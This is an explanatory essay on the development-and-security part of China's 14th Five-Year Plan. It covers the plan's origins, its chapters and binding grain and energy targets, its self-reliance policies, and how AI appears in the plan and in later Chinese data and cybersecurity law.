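# Coordinating development and security in China's 14th Five-Year Plan

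## Where did the plan's part on development and security come from, and was it the first?

A five-year plan sets out what the Chinese government wants the economy, the state and society to achieve over the next five years. China has drawn up such plans since the 1950s, at first on the Soviet model. Salát, in *A Kínai Népköztársaság 15. ötéves terve*, describes the recent ones as strategic guides for decision-makers at various levels that, unlike the plans of Mao's time, do not prioritize heavy industry and contain few hard output figures.

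The 14th plan, which covers 2021 to 2025, has nineteen parts. Part Fifteen is about "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全), the principle that the state should plan for growth and security together. The phrase is part of Xi Jinping's security doctrine, and some translators write "integrating" or "balancing" instead of "coordinating". Some features of Part Fifteen were new, but the 13th plan already had a chapter on national security, so the several accounts that treat the part, or the Party document behind it, as the first of its kind are only partly right.

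### How a Party Proposal becomes a plan

China produces two main documents for each five-year plan. The Communist Party's Central Committee, which meets in full session (a plenum) about once a year, first adopts the Party Proposal, a set of recommendations. About five months later the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approves the Outline, which is the plan itself. The government uses "outline" for the longest and most authoritative version of a plan, according to a note in *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Until the Congress votes, the text is a draft and may still change slightly, as the newsletter Pekingnology pointed out in *Select translations of the 14th FYP (2021-2025) and Objectives through 2035*.

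Preparation starts long before either document appears. According to a timeline by the American think tank FPRI (2026), preliminary research for the 15th plan began in March 2024, and work on its basic ideas followed that October. Drafting for the Outline started in March 2025, the Proposal came out in October 2025, and the Outline was approved in March 2026. Officials therefore start work on the Outline before the Party publishes its recommendations for it.

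Xi's *关于《中共中央关于制定国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和二〇三五年远景目标的建议》的说明*, usually called the Explanation, is the fullest account of how the 14th plan's Proposal came about. It is the speech in which he presented the draft to the plenum, and the news site Huanqiu dates it to 26 October 2020. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, had decided in March that the plenum would take up the plan, and had put Xi in charge of the drafting group, which first met in full on 13 April. Over the summer he held meetings with entrepreneurs, scientists, economists and grassroots representatives. Two weeks of online consultation in August drew more than a million messages, which officials condensed into about a thousand suggestions.

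The plenum adopted the CPC Central Committee's Proposal, *中共中央关于制定国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和二〇三五年远景目标的建议* (2020), on 29 October. The Politburo reviewed the draft Outline on 26 February 2021, according to the contents list of *党支部学习资料汇编* (2021), a Peking University reader for Party branches. The Congress approved the Outline in March.

Some regions and departments wanted the Proposal to set a growth rate for 2021–2025, but the drafters declined. Xi told the plenum that the Central Committee's recommendations were mainly meant to set the broad direction and the major strategies. Numbers could follow in the Outline. The Proposal's section on security therefore has no targets, and the plan's security indicators first appeared in the Outline.

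### A doctrine, and a word with two meanings

Xi introduced holistic national security (总体国家安全观) in April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body he chairs that coordinates security work across Party and state. The doctrine extends national security beyond defence and counter-espionage to many other fields, including the economy, finance, the internet, food, energy, ecology and interests abroad. Political security comes first, which in the Proposal means the security of state power, the political system and ideology.

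In December 2020 Xi condensed the doctrine into ten requirements. The notes to *Integrate Development and Security, Consolidate a Protective Barrier Around the State*, the Center for Strategic Translation's annotated translation of a Chinese article on the subject, list all ten. They include the Party's absolute leadership over national security work, the people's security as its purpose, the predominance of political security, and the coordination of development and security. The phrase in the plan is therefore one part of a larger doctrine, and readers who see it only in an economic document can easily miss how much of that doctrine concerns the Party's hold on power.

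The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them. The Proposal's section on the subject uses the word in the terms for both national security and workplace safety, which covers mines, chemical plants and building sites. In the official English translation of the previous plan, *The 13th Five-Year Plan for Economic and Social Development* (Central Compilation & Translation Press, 2016), a chapter headed "Improve Public Security Systems" covers industrial accidents, floods and emergency response as well as crime.

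Johnson (2025), in *A Five-Year Plan for Managed Confrontation*, notes that "security" appears more often in the 2020 plenum communiqué than in the 2015 one, and takes this as a sign that development and defence were merging. But *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a count of the word can include mine safety as well as state security, and it can't show such a merger unless each use is checked.

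### The phrase before the plan

In the official history, the phrase steadily gained status. *Strengthening Security Through Development and Seeking Development Amidst Security*, a January 2026 article by Li and Wu, begins with the Commission's first meeting in April 2014, where Xi called development the foundation of security, and security the condition for development. That November, at a central conference on foreign affairs, he spoke of coordinating development and security as two major tasks. The 19th Party Congress in October 2017 then made their coordination a major principle of the Party's governance.

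Li and Wu leave out an earlier pairing of development and security in a five-year plan. The 13th plan was approved in 2016, more than four years before the Fifth Plenum, and its part on defence begins, in the official English, "We will stress both development and national security". There the pairing introduces a programme for joining military and civilian industry, so its scope is much narrower than it became in 2020.

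The pandemic gave the idea economic content it had lacked. In April 2020, the month the drafting group first met, Xi told the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, the Party's economic policy body, that the pandemic was a "stress test". According to Johnson, Xi wanted supply chains that China could control and rely on, with a domestic backup for each critical input. He also wanted to "tighten the dependence of international industrial chains on China", so that the country could deter foreigners from cutting off supplies and hit back if they did. The Party journal *Qiushi* published the speech on 31 October, two days after the plenum adopted the Proposal.

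Johnson regards this speech as the doctrinal foundation of the 14th plan and reads the plan as preparation for a long confrontation with the United States. The defensive half of the speech appears in the Proposal. The section on industry calls for supply chains that are "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控), and the item on economic security aims to make key industries, infrastructure, strategic resources and major technologies "secure and controllable" (安全可控), meaning that they should not depend on anything others can cut off or compromise. The other half is absent from the Proposal's economic sections, which never mention deterring or retaliating against foreign supply cuts. The drafters may have thought such language unfit for a public document, but in that case the evidence for the more combative reading comes from the speech and later conduct, not from the plan's wording.

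### What Xi told the plenum

Xi commented on seven points of the draft, and the fifth was coordinating development and security. He began by saying that security is the precondition of development and development is the guarantee of security, a new version of the formula from 2014. Both halves mean much the same as before, but security now comes first.

His reason was that China was in a period in which contradictions and risks of every kind break out easily, and that both foreseeable and unforeseeable dangers were clearly increasing. He said officials should therefore estimate difficulties more fully, think about risks more deeply, close gaps and strengthen weak points. He named no country or event in this passage, though elsewhere in the speech he mentioned the pandemic, protectionism and a turn against globalisation. He said the draft had a dedicated chapter (专章) "on the basis of this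 understanding".

That chapter covers more than the English phrase suggests. Xi describes it as making arrangements for coordinating development and security, speeding up the modernisation of the armed forces, "and so on". The Proposal treats these in two separate sections, 13 and 14. Chinese nouns have no plural form, so Xi may have meant "dedicated chapters".

The Explanation also records requests for more on security from those consulted on the draft. The Party sent the draft out for comment on 10 August to a limited circle inside the Party, including retired leaders, and consulted the small non-Communist parties and the national business federation. Xi sorted the replies into ten groups, three of which touch on security. In one, respondents asked for more on national security, among several other subjects. In another, they wanted the guiding thought and principles to put more weight on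 several ideas, including coordinating development and security. In the third, they wanted national security in a more prominent place, with fuller treatment of economic security and social stability.

The drafters accepted what they could, making 366 changes that covered 546 suggestions. Xi did not say which changes answered which request. The requests were to expand and emphasise the material on security, which implies that the August draft already had some and that the consultation added to it. This is also Xi's own account, given to an audience that was about to vote, so he was unlikely to dwell on anyone who had asked for less.

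Xi did not call the security chapter a first, which matters for whether it was one. A few paragraphs earlier, he had told the plenum that the Proposal's wording on "common prosperity", the aim of narrowing income gaps, was appearing in a plenum document for the first time.

### Testing the claim of a first

The claim dates from six weeks later, when the Politburo held a study session on national security on 11 December 2020. The Jamestown Foundation's *Year-End CCP Politburo Meetings Stress Political Loyalty* describes the session, at which Yuan Peng, the head of a think tank on international relations, was the guest speaker. Xi said that the Proposal had for the first time (首次) written coordinating development and security into the guiding thought for the 14th plan period, and had set out arrangements in a dedicated chapter. In the Chinese sentence, "for the first time" comes before both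 verbs, so it could apply only to the change in the guiding thought or also to the dedicated chapter.

The official English version, *Pursue a Holistic Approach to National Security* (Xi, 2023), ties the claim of a first to the guiding principles and mentions the chapter separately, as does China Daily's *National security matters to prosperity, Xi stresses* (2020). Pekingnology's translation calls both "a historic first". A comment in *Xi Jinping Chairs Politburo Meeting on December 11*, from the Indian think tank CCAS, goes further and says the Party gave a five-year plan "an entire chapter dedicated to national security" for the first time.

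That last version is wrong about five-year plans, because the 13th plan's Outline already had a chapter on security, Chapter 73, "Develop the National Security System". The chapter opens with a commitment to Xi's doctrine, which Central Compilation & Translation Press translates as "the integrative national security concept". Its four sections cover institutions, the security of political power and sovereignty, economic risks, and law. It already includes much of what readers in 2021 took for new, including security reviews, risk assessments for major projects and policies, strategic reserves, and legislation on export control and foreign investment.

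Proposals and outlines are harder to compare because they number their contents differently. The Proposal of 2020 has fifteen sections and sixty numbered items. Security is section 13, with items 49 to 52, which is what Xi meant by a dedicated chapter. The Outline is divided into parts (篇) and then chapters (章), and security is Part Fifteen, Chapters 52 to 55. In the English contents list of the Fujian Provincial Government's *Outline of the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021-2025)*, the part on defence follows at Chapter 56. One section with four items thus became one part with four chapters, and the apparent growth from one chapter to four between October and March comes from the difference in numbering.

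The four items all have forerunners in the 13th plan, all of them in Part XVII, on social governance.

| Section 13 of the Proposal (2020) | Nearest match in the 13th plan's Outline (2016) |
|---|---|
| Item 49: national security system, political security | Chapter 73, sections 1, 2 and 4 |
| Item 50: economic security | Chapter 73, section 3 |
| Item 51: protection of life (industrial accidents, disasters, emergencies) | Chapter 72, sections 1, 2 and 4 |
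| Item 52: social stability (disputes, petitions, crime) | Chapter 70, section 6; Chapter 72, section 3 |

The 2020 Proposals moved these subjects out of social governance and into a section of their own, leaving social governance as one item in the section on people's living standards. The Outline kept this change, giving a whole part to a subject that had previously filled two chapters and some of a third. The new section's title combines "coordinating development and security" with the goal of a "Peaceful China". The 13th plan had already used "Peaceful China" in Chapter 72, but no earlier plan had used "coordinating development and security" in the title of a part. The 12th plan, for 2011 to 2015, predates the doctrine.

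The treatment of economic security also changed. In 2016 the section on it dealt largely with finance: local government debt, bad loans, illegal fundraising, liquidity, and the financial risks of cutting overcapacity. By 2020 only one sentence, about avoiding systemic risk, covered finance. The item led instead with control over industries, infrastructure, resources and technology, and with a project to survey how competitive China's industries were. This emphasis fits the worries about supply chains in Xi's speech in April.

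The largest novelty is the pairing of security with development, which extends well beyond section 13. The seven-character phrase for "coordinating development and security" appears in the very long sentence that sets out the plan's guiding thought. The Proposal's principles for the period also add "more secure" to the qualities that growth should have, alongside higher quality, efficiency, fairness and sustainability. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integrated Planning of Development and Security* describes Xi's security and development doctrines as originally distinct frameworks that have become increasingly intertwined. Pei (2025), in *Same Strategy, But Different Emphasis*, dates a "security-centered development strategy" to October 2020. That date is at least four years too late for the topics themselves, but it fits the instruction at the head of section 13 that officials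 build security into every field and stage of national development.

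## What does the part say, and how does it put security into economic and technology planning?

Part Fifteen has a one-paragraph preamble and four chapters, which cover subjects from ideology to mine safety and contain few numbers. Other parts of the Outline give its goals much of their force. A table of indicators near the front includes two binding security targets, and a chapter at the end sets out how officials must carry out the plan. The chapters on science and manufacturing make security a factor in choosing research fields and designing supply chains.

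The original text is the Chinese government's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和2035年远景目标纲要* (2021). Its two English versions differ from it in several places that affect how a reader understands the security goals.

### The preamble and the four chapters

The preamble repeats Xi's doctrine of holistic national security and adds an instruction for planners to carry "secure development" (安全发展) through every field and the whole process of national development. CSET translates this as having "national security permeate" all fields, and the English version from the Fujian Provincial Government has "national security imperatives". The Chinese phrase is milder. It can also mean "safe development", and it describes a quality that growth should have.

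Chapter 52, on the national security system, ranks the kinds of security. The people's security is the purpose, political security the root and economic security the foundation, while military, technological, cultural and social security support the rest. The government promises better leadership, laws, public education and enforcement. It also promises to protect state power, the political system and ideology, strengthen cybersecurity, and guard against subversion and separatism by "hostile forces". In one clause, it promises security in "new-type fields" (新型领域), which the chapter does not list. CSET's translation includes a slightly different Chinese term, 新兴领域 ("emerging fields"), and the Fujian version omits the clause. The chapter has no projects or targets, so there is little to check the government's performance against.

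Chapter 53, on economic security, is more concrete. For food, the government set three levels of ambition: "absolute security" for the grain that people eat directly, basic self-sufficiency in cereals as a whole, and ample supplies of other important farm products. For energy, it wanted coal as a backstop, China's own resources to cover "core" demand for oil and gas, and a stable power supply. The text doesn't define core demand, so it is unclear how much oil China could import and still meet the goal.

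The Outline gives finance a full section in this chapter, while the Proposal gave it only one sentence. The section covers bad loans, shadow banking (lending outside the regular banking system), hidden local government debt, bond defaults and cross-border capital flows. The shift from finance towards supply chains between the 13th plan and the Proposal is therefore much weaker in the 14th plan itself.

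In Chapter 54, *anquan* mostly means "safety". It covers workplace accidents, food and medicines, biosafety, and emergency services. Among other things, the government wanted robots to take over dangerous jobs, manufacturers to make important medicines traceable from source to patient, and courts to be able to award punitive damages in public-interest cases over unsafe food.

The section on biosafety, written a year into the pandemic, calls for a national warning system, a single channel for information about major incidents, stricter controls at ports and more high-security laboratories. It also calls for a mechanism to assess the risks of biotechnology research and development, which is the only commitment in Part Fifteen to assess the risks of research itself. The other chapters deal with technology only as something to acquire, use or protect.

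Chapter 55 is about social stability. Its model for handling disputes is the "Fengqiao experience", named after a town that Mao praised in 1963 for settling conflicts locally instead of referring them to higher authorities. The rest covers a big-data platform for the police and crime, including drugs, terrorism, gangs and online fraud. CSET's translation makes some of this look more ideological than it is by rendering the campaign against organised crime (扫黑除恶) as the "elimination of immorality" and security at border crossings (国门安全) as "national security".

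### How the instruments work

The same few instruments recur across these chapters, and risk warning is the most common. Officials monitor a field for signs of trouble, alert the responsible agencies and coordinate a response before the damage spreads. The finance section has the fullest version, which runs from prevention and early warning to handling and accountability, with duties for both the regulators and the local governments where the trouble arises. The Outline sets no thresholds for a warning, so the agencies have to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

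In a security review, a government agency examines an investment, a purchase or a computer system before it goes ahead, and can refuse it or attach conditions. Chapter 52 has only a short clause on improving the review system, but Chapter 18, on the digital economy, also provides for cybersecurity reviews, and Chapter 40, on opening the economy to the world, has a section on security safeguards.

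To prepare for supply failures, the government planned larger stocks of oil and gas, held partly by the state and partly by companies as a social obligation, as well as more coal storage and better management of the central grain reserve. The plan also provides for bases in Inner Mongolia, Shaanxi, Shanxi and Xinjiang that turn coal into oil and gas, with the stated purpose of building up reserves of capacity and technology. These plants give China a way to make fuel from its own coal if imports stop.

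Diversified imports reduce China's dependence on any one supplier, but they offer less protection against a worldwide shortage or a blockade. The energy section therefore combines new sources of oil and gas with protection for shipping routes and other "key nodes". The government also wanted trading centres and pricing arrangements that put China first, with more trade settled in its own currency. For food, it wanted to build up large Chinese grain traders that operate internationally. The strategy in Chapter 53 thus includes continued imports of both food and fuel alongside self-sufficiency.

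The Outline sets "secure and controllable" as the standard for important industries, infrastructure, strategic resources and major technologies. The section on finance applies it to the core technology in financial computer systems, and the section on food uses a related phrase, "autonomous and controllable", for improved seed varieties. The Fujian version of the chapter's opening instead has the government keeping "under control risks to key industries", which turns a goal about who controls a technology into ordinary risk management. The Outline gives no test for when a technology is controllable enough, so a ministry could read the standard as a ban on foreign suppliers or as a requirement to have a second source.

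The plan called for work on "chokepoint" (卡脖子) seed technologies, which outsiders could use to put pressure on China. China Information News (2025), the statistics bureau's newspaper, reported that the chokepoint problem had eased by the end of 2024 and that varieties bred in China covered more than 95 percent of the crop area. Because this figure measures area, it can hide dependence on foreign seed for crops that take up little land.

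Personal responsibility ties officials' careers to these national goals. Provincial governors are responsible for grain, and mayors for the "vegetable basket", the supply of fresh food to cities. Local Party leaders share this responsibility with the heads of government. Under Chapter 65, on implementation, results under the plan also count in local leaders' assessments.

Chapter 65 divides the plan's goals into two groups. The first covers binding indicators, major projects, and tasks in fields such as public services, the environment and "security assurance". Officials must assign responsibility for these, set a schedule and use public resources to complete them on time. The second covers anticipated indicators and tasks such as industrial development, for which the government relies mainly on companies and the market. Much of Part Fifteen belongs to the first, stricter group, even where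 it sets no numerical target.

The plan's table of economic security projects shows where the government expected to build:

| Project | What the government planned |
|---|---|
| Grain storage | Modern granaries, large logistics hubs and better emergency distribution |
| Oil and gas | More exploration in four western basins, steady output from older eastern fields, shale gas, and trial extraction of gas hydrates in the South China Sea |
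| Coal-to-oil and coal-to-gas bases | Five named areas, including Ordos and Hami |
| Electricity | Strong local grids, backup power for important users, and a test environment for cybersecurity |
| Minerals | 100 to 200 prospecting areas for oil, gas, uranium, copper, aluminium and other resources, leading to 200 to 300 targets for commercial exploration |
| Emergency response | Six regional rescue centres and three regional stores of nuclear and radiation monitoring supplies |

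Chapter 65 gives these projects a claim on money and land. Central government funds go first to the plan's major tasks and projects, and listed projects get simpler approvals. Almost all the projects in the table are physical, such as granaries, wells, power lines and mines. Apart from cybersecurity systems for the power industry, the table has no semiconductor or software projects, because the plan covers those fields in its chapters on science and manufacturing.

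### Two binding indicators

The clearest example of security as a planning target is the Outline's table of main indicators. It has twenty, in five categories.

| Category | Indicators | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Economic development | 3 | 0 |
| Innovation | 3 | 0 |
| Well-being | 7 | 1 |
| Green ecology | 5 | 5 |
| Security assurance | 2 | 2 |

The two security indicators are the capacity to produce grain and energy. By 2025, grain capacity had to exceed 650 million tonnes a year, and energy capacity 4.6 billion tonnes of coal equivalent, a unit that puts different fuels on one scale. The Chinese government's text marks both figures as minimums with "greater than" signs, but CSET's table has "less than" signs.

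Economic growth, by contrast, has no five-year target. The government promised to keep it "within a reasonable range" and to propose a figure each year according to conditions. Officials could therefore adjust the growth target, but not the floors for grain and energy. The plan also set binding targets outside security. Of its eight binding indicators, five are environmental and one is the average number of years that people of working age have spent in education.

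The security category was new. The 13th plan's table covered only economic development, innovation, well-being, and resources and the environment. The addition of a security category in 2021 is one of the firmer signs that the doctrine affected the form of the plan, although the goals themselves were familiar. According to the Outline's review of 2016–2020, the annual grain harvest stayed above 1.3 trillion jin (a jin is half a kilogram), or 650 million tonnes, which is the same as the new floor. (CSET's note mistakenly converts it to about 860 million tons.) The grain target therefore required the government to protect a level that China had already reached.

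According to official figures, China met both targets. Energy capacity was 4.98 billion tonnes of coal equivalent in 2024, about 8 percent above the floor a year early. China Information News (2026) reported a 2025 grain harvest of 1.4298 trillion jin (about 715 million tonnes), 10 percent above the floor.

The grain figure measures the harvest, which is what farmers bring in during one year and varies with the weather, prices and the area sown. Capacity is what the country's land, irrigation, seeds and machinery could produce under normal conditions. A drought can ruin a harvest without reducing capacity, and unusually good weather can push a harvest above it. The newspaper treats the harvest as a sign of growing capacity, which is reasonable here because the harvest was above 700 million tonnes two years running, and luck is unlikely to explain a margin of this size.

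The plan defines energy capacity as the total production capacity for coal, oil, natural gas and non-fossil energy. This total counts coal the same as oil with equal energy content, although lorries and aircraft cannot easily switch between them. China could therefore meet the target by opening coal mines or building wind farms while becoming more dependent on foreign oil. The grain indicator has a similar gap, since harvests and imports can rise together. Both indicators measure how much China can produce, which is only part of what Chapter 53 means by security. They do not cover the size of reserves, the spread of suppliers or the safety of shipping routes.

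### Research and self-reliance

Part Two of the Outline, on innovation, makes "self-reliance and self-strengthening in science and technology" (科技自立自强) the strategic support for national development. The Fujian version replaces the phrase with a sentence on the growing strategic importance of science. A reader who relied on that version would miss the main link between the plan's innovation and security policies.

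The government also considers security when deciding which scientific research to support. In Chapter 4, it commits to setting up strategic research programmes in basic and core fields that affect "national security and overall development". It names eight frontier areas: AI, quantum information, integrated circuits, life and health, brain science, the breeding of crops and livestock, aerospace, and the deep earth and deep sea. Because the criterion combines security with development, the list does not show which of the two was the reason for including each field.

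A second list, based on the country's urgent and long-term needs, is closer in subject to Part Fifteen. It covers infectious diseases and biosafety, medicines and medical equipment, key components and basic materials, and oil and gas exploration. Chapter 54 also covers biosafety, Chapter 53 also covers oil and gas, and the breeding research on the first list matches the concern about seeds. In these cases the plan gives the same problem to both the officials responsible for supply and those responsible for research.

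To promote self-reliance in integrated circuits, the plan sets research goals that include design software, key manufacturing equipment, high-purity materials and advanced production processes, as well as memory and power chips. Much of this list covers tools and materials that chipmakers need. A foreign supplier could stop chip production by withholding them, even if it kept selling finished chips.

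To reach such goals, the government planned a network of national laboratories and a "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), in which the state directs companies, universities and institutes towards chosen technologies while keeping a market economy. It also tried to create customers for new Chinese products. A factory that buys the first unit of a new Chinese machine risks the machine failing, and may prefer a proven foreign model. The plan therefore supports insurance for first units and uses government purchasing to favour innovative products. Chapter 8 extends the idea to the first batches of new materials and the first versions of software.

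The Outline seeks self-reliance while keeping China open to foreign science. Chapter 7 promises a more open strategy for cooperation, including joint research on climate and health and a research fund open to the world. Chapter 13 encourages foreign companies to set up research centres in China and take part in state research programmes. These provisions fit a policy of avoiding dependence in critical fields while continuing to learn from abroad, but the Outline gives no rule for cases where the two aims conflict.

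### Supply chains

Chapter 8 applies the same thinking to manufacturing. Its guiding phrase is "autonomous and controllable, secure and efficient". It tells planners to weigh both economic efficiency and security when they design supply chains for each sector. They should fill gaps in components, materials and basic software, diversify suppliers, and try to keep the key links of each chain in China. Companies that leave the expensive coastal provinces should find it easier to move to the centre, west or north-east of the country than to go abroad. The government also wanted to keep manufacturing's share of the economy roughly stable.

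In Chapter 8, the government also planned to strengthen whole supply chains in fields where China already had advantages, such as high-speed rail, power equipment, new energy and shipbuilding. The stated aim is competitiveness, though stronger positions in these fields could also serve the deterrence that Xi described in April 2020.

This work draws on a "technical and economic security assessment" and on the survey of industrial competitiveness already in the Proposal. In principle, these would let planners identify the weak parts of a chain before a crisis. State ownership is another tool. In Chapter 19 the government directs state capital towards industries that matter for national security and the lifelines of the economy, and towards emerging industries of strategic importance.

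Planning rules pass these priorities down the government. Chapter 64 requires ministries and provinces to check major draft plans against the Outline, including on risk prevention, before submitting them for approval. The energy plan for the same period (“十四五”现代能源体系规划) reflects this, with a chapter on making energy supply chains more stable and secure. This procedure can extend the preamble's instruction about "every field" to plans written by officials with no security role.

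The targets for technology are still softer than those for grain and energy. Research and development spending was to grow by more than 7 percent a year, and the number of high-value patents per 10,000 people was to rise from 6.3 to 12, but both targets are anticipated, not binding. Neither measures self-reliance, since a country can increase both while importing the machines that make its chips. The Outline has no figure for the share of critical components that China should be able to produce itself.

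## What place does AI have in the plan and in the policy that followed?

Part Fifteen never mentions AI. Chapter 52 promises security in "emerging fields" without listing them, and Chapter 55 calls for an "intelligentized" (智能化) system of public security. This is the usual Chinese term for adding AI and data analysis to existing work, in this case policing. AI appears elsewhere in the Outline, mostly in the chapters on research and the digital economy, where the government treated it as a technology to develop. From 2023 Chinese leaders and regulators paid much more attention to AI's risks, often in language that resembles the plan's, though much of that language predated the plan or came from later Party meetings.

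### AI in the text of the 14th plan

Chapter 4, on research, lists AI among the subjects for new national laboratories and puts it first among the frontier fields tied to both security and development. In CSET's translation, the goals for AI include basic theory, dedicated chips, and open-source platforms such as deep learning frameworks, the software developers use to build and train neural networks. These goals are linked to security through independence from foreign suppliers. The table of research projects includes "key biosafety technologies" under biotechnology but has no goal of making AI systems safe.

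Part Five, on the digital economy, lists AI as one of seven key industries. The government wanted datasets for important sectors and products such as smart medical equipment, delivery vehicles and identification systems. The entries for cloud computing, the industrial internet and blockchain each mention security or supervision, but the entry for AI does not. These tables are compressed lists, so one omission would mean little, but its absence from both tables suggests that the drafters, writing some twenty months before the release of ChatGPT, did not yet think of AI as a hazard.

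In one of two passages in Chapter 18 that come closer to regulation, the government undertook to explore rules for autonomous driving, online healthcare, financial technology and smart delivery, and to improve ethics review. All four can depend on AI, and a self-driving car can malfunction and hit someone without any attacker being involved. The plan thus provided for experiments with particular products and did not envisage a general AI law.

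The other passage, in the section on cybersecurity, is a promise to "accelerate the innovation of AI security technology". This could mean technology that protects AI systems from attack, or AI that protects computer networks. Both readings fit the surrounding lines, which are about cybersecurity research and the competitiveness of the cybersecurity industry. The Chinese wording could also mean technology that stops AI systems from causing harm, but that reading doesn't fit the context.

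AI *anquan* can mean protection from attack, technological independence, or preventing harm from AI systems. In later policy it can also mean political control over what AI systems produce. The 14th plan mostly covers technological independence, with little on harm from AI systems.

### The principle in data law

The Data Security Law does not mention AI, but it affected AI developers because they train models on data. The legislature adopted it on 10 June 2021, three months after approving the Outline, and it took effect on 1 September. In the official English version of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), Article 13 requires the state to "make an overall plan to coordinate development and security". Under the article, the use of data and the growth of industry should promote data security, and data security should support both.

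Article 13 places this duty on the state but sets no test of whether the state has met it. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), from a Stanford University project, shows that companies' duties are in other articles. Anyone who handles data must set up a security management system, monitor risks, and report incidents to users and the authorities. Handlers of "important data" must also send regulators periodic risk assessments. Breaches carry fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, rising to 2 million after serious consequences such as a large leak, and up to 10 million where "core national data" are involved. Article 13 carries no penalty and a company cannot break it, but officials may use it to interpret the rest of the law.

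Article 5 matters more in practice. It puts a "central leading authority for national security" in charge of data security strategy, and the law firm Han Kun identifies this authority as the Central National Security Commission. This gave a Party body a statutory role in a field that every AI developer depends on. Article 24 adds national security reviews of data processing, whose decisions are final.

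The wording of Article 13 may come directly from the five-year plan. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) of the July 2020 draft, the matching article "places equal emphasis on safeguarding data security and promoting data development and use". The new phrase replaced "equal emphasis" at some point in the next eleven months, during which the Party adopted its Proposal and the Congress approved the Outline.

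The dates are consistent with influence from the plan, but they don't prove it. Xi had used the phrase since 2014, and the July 2020 draft already invoked his doctrine of holistic national security, so the legislators could have taken the words from him. Chapter 18 of the plan calls for faster legislation on data security, but the draft law was already eight months old when the Congress approved that chapter, so the plan was endorsing work already under way.

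### The Commission and the rules for generative AI

The Commission took up AI on 30 May 2023, at its first meeting after the 20th Party Congress. Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023) reports that the meeting asked officials to protect political security and improve the "security governance" of AI and online data. The Chinese readout gives these as separate items in a list of five, followed by an early-warning system, legislation and public education. The English report puts them in one clause, which could wrongly suggest that the Commission saw AI mainly as a threat to Party rule. The Chinese readout doesn't describe any risk from AI, so it is unclear which kind of *anquan* the Commission had in mind.

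The meeting also called for the "deep integration" of development and security, a stronger term than "coordination". It adopted a document on building a national system for security risk monitoring and early warning, a measure that recurs throughout Part Fifteen. The meeting is good evidence that the Commission, the doctrine's main institution, had begun to treat AI as part of its work. It is weaker evidence that the Commission started China's regulation of AI, because the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had already published draft rules for generative AI in April.

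The regulator and six other agencies issued the final version in July 2023 as interim measures, in force from 15 August. Article 3 commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重), a principle that the April draft lacked. This is close to the formula legislators removed from the Data Security Law two years earlier. If the plan's wording had been passed down from document to document, the regulators would more likely have written "coordinating". They cited the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, not the plan, as their legal basis.

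The changes between draft and final text show what the balance meant in practice:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Covered, along with public services | Exempt if the developer offers no service to the public in China |
| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to improve accuracy |
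| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that can sway public opinion or mobilise society |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" and not incite subversion | The same |

The regulators relaxed the rules that would have burdened developers most and kept the political ones. A company could experiment freely with a model in its own laboratory, but it was responsible for the model's output once the public could use it. The measures also cover privacy, discrimination and intellectual property, so censorship was not their only purpose. Still, a service's potential influence on public opinion triggers a security assessment, and *anquan* here largely means political control.

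### From Party meetings to the Cybersecurity Law

In July 2024 the Central Committee's Third Plenum adopted a decision on reform that called for a system of AI safety supervision (人工智能安全监管制度). The call appears in the part on national security, in an item on public safety that also covers workplace accidents, food, medicines and biosafety. The item pairs AI with cybersecurity, but its other subjects suggest a focus on preventing harm. A separate line on managing generative AI appears in the part on culture, next to the control of online content. By then the Party was treating AI both as a possible hazard and as a source of information it wished to control.

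On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since October 2018. According to the state media summary in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi spoke at length about development before he discussed risk. He wanted China to master advanced chips and basic software and to build an "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) foundation for AI. He then said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for faster lawmaking and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, all to ensure the "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI".

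Xi uses "controllable" in two senses in this speech. A chip is controllable in the first sense if no foreign government can cut off the supply, and an AI system is controllable in the second if it does what its operators intend. A model can behave safely or dangerously whether it relies on Chinese or American chips, so progress towards one goal is not evidence of progress towards the other, though officials can use the same word to report both. The summary does not contain the phrase "coordinating development and security", although Xi plainly discussed both.

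A month later, the State Council Information Office published *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), the government's first white paper on national security. It includes a section on keeping emerging fields "safe and reliable" (安全可靠). Part Four is titled "consolidate security through development, and seek development amid security" (在发展中固安全，在安全中谋发展). White papers explain policy to the public and create no legal duties, but this one's new wording of the principle soon appeared in the next five-year plan.

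On 28 October 2025, China's legislature added both the principle and provisions on AI to the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The new Article 3 requires cybersecurity work to follow the Party's leadership, apply holistic national security, and "coordinate development and security". The new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen risk assessment and safety supervision. Its second paragraph supports using AI to defend networks.

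Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the change as embedding AI governance in "a fundamental national security law". That is a fair description of the law's rank, but the AI article itself contains only commitments by the state. A spokesman for the legislature called it a "provision of principle" (原则性规定), according to CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). The amendment raised several fines for companies, but only for breaches of other articles. The interim measures of 2023 contain more rules that AI companies must follow.

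The legislature also left a rare record of where the new articles came from. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) translates the report of the committee that reviewed the bill. Some legislators had asked for the law to include Xi's thinking on making China a "cyber power", and the committee responded with Article 3. Legislators, local authorities and members of the public had asked for a response to the rapid growth of AI, which led to Article 20. The committee's report refers generally to carrying out the Central Committee's decisions but does not mention the five-year plan.

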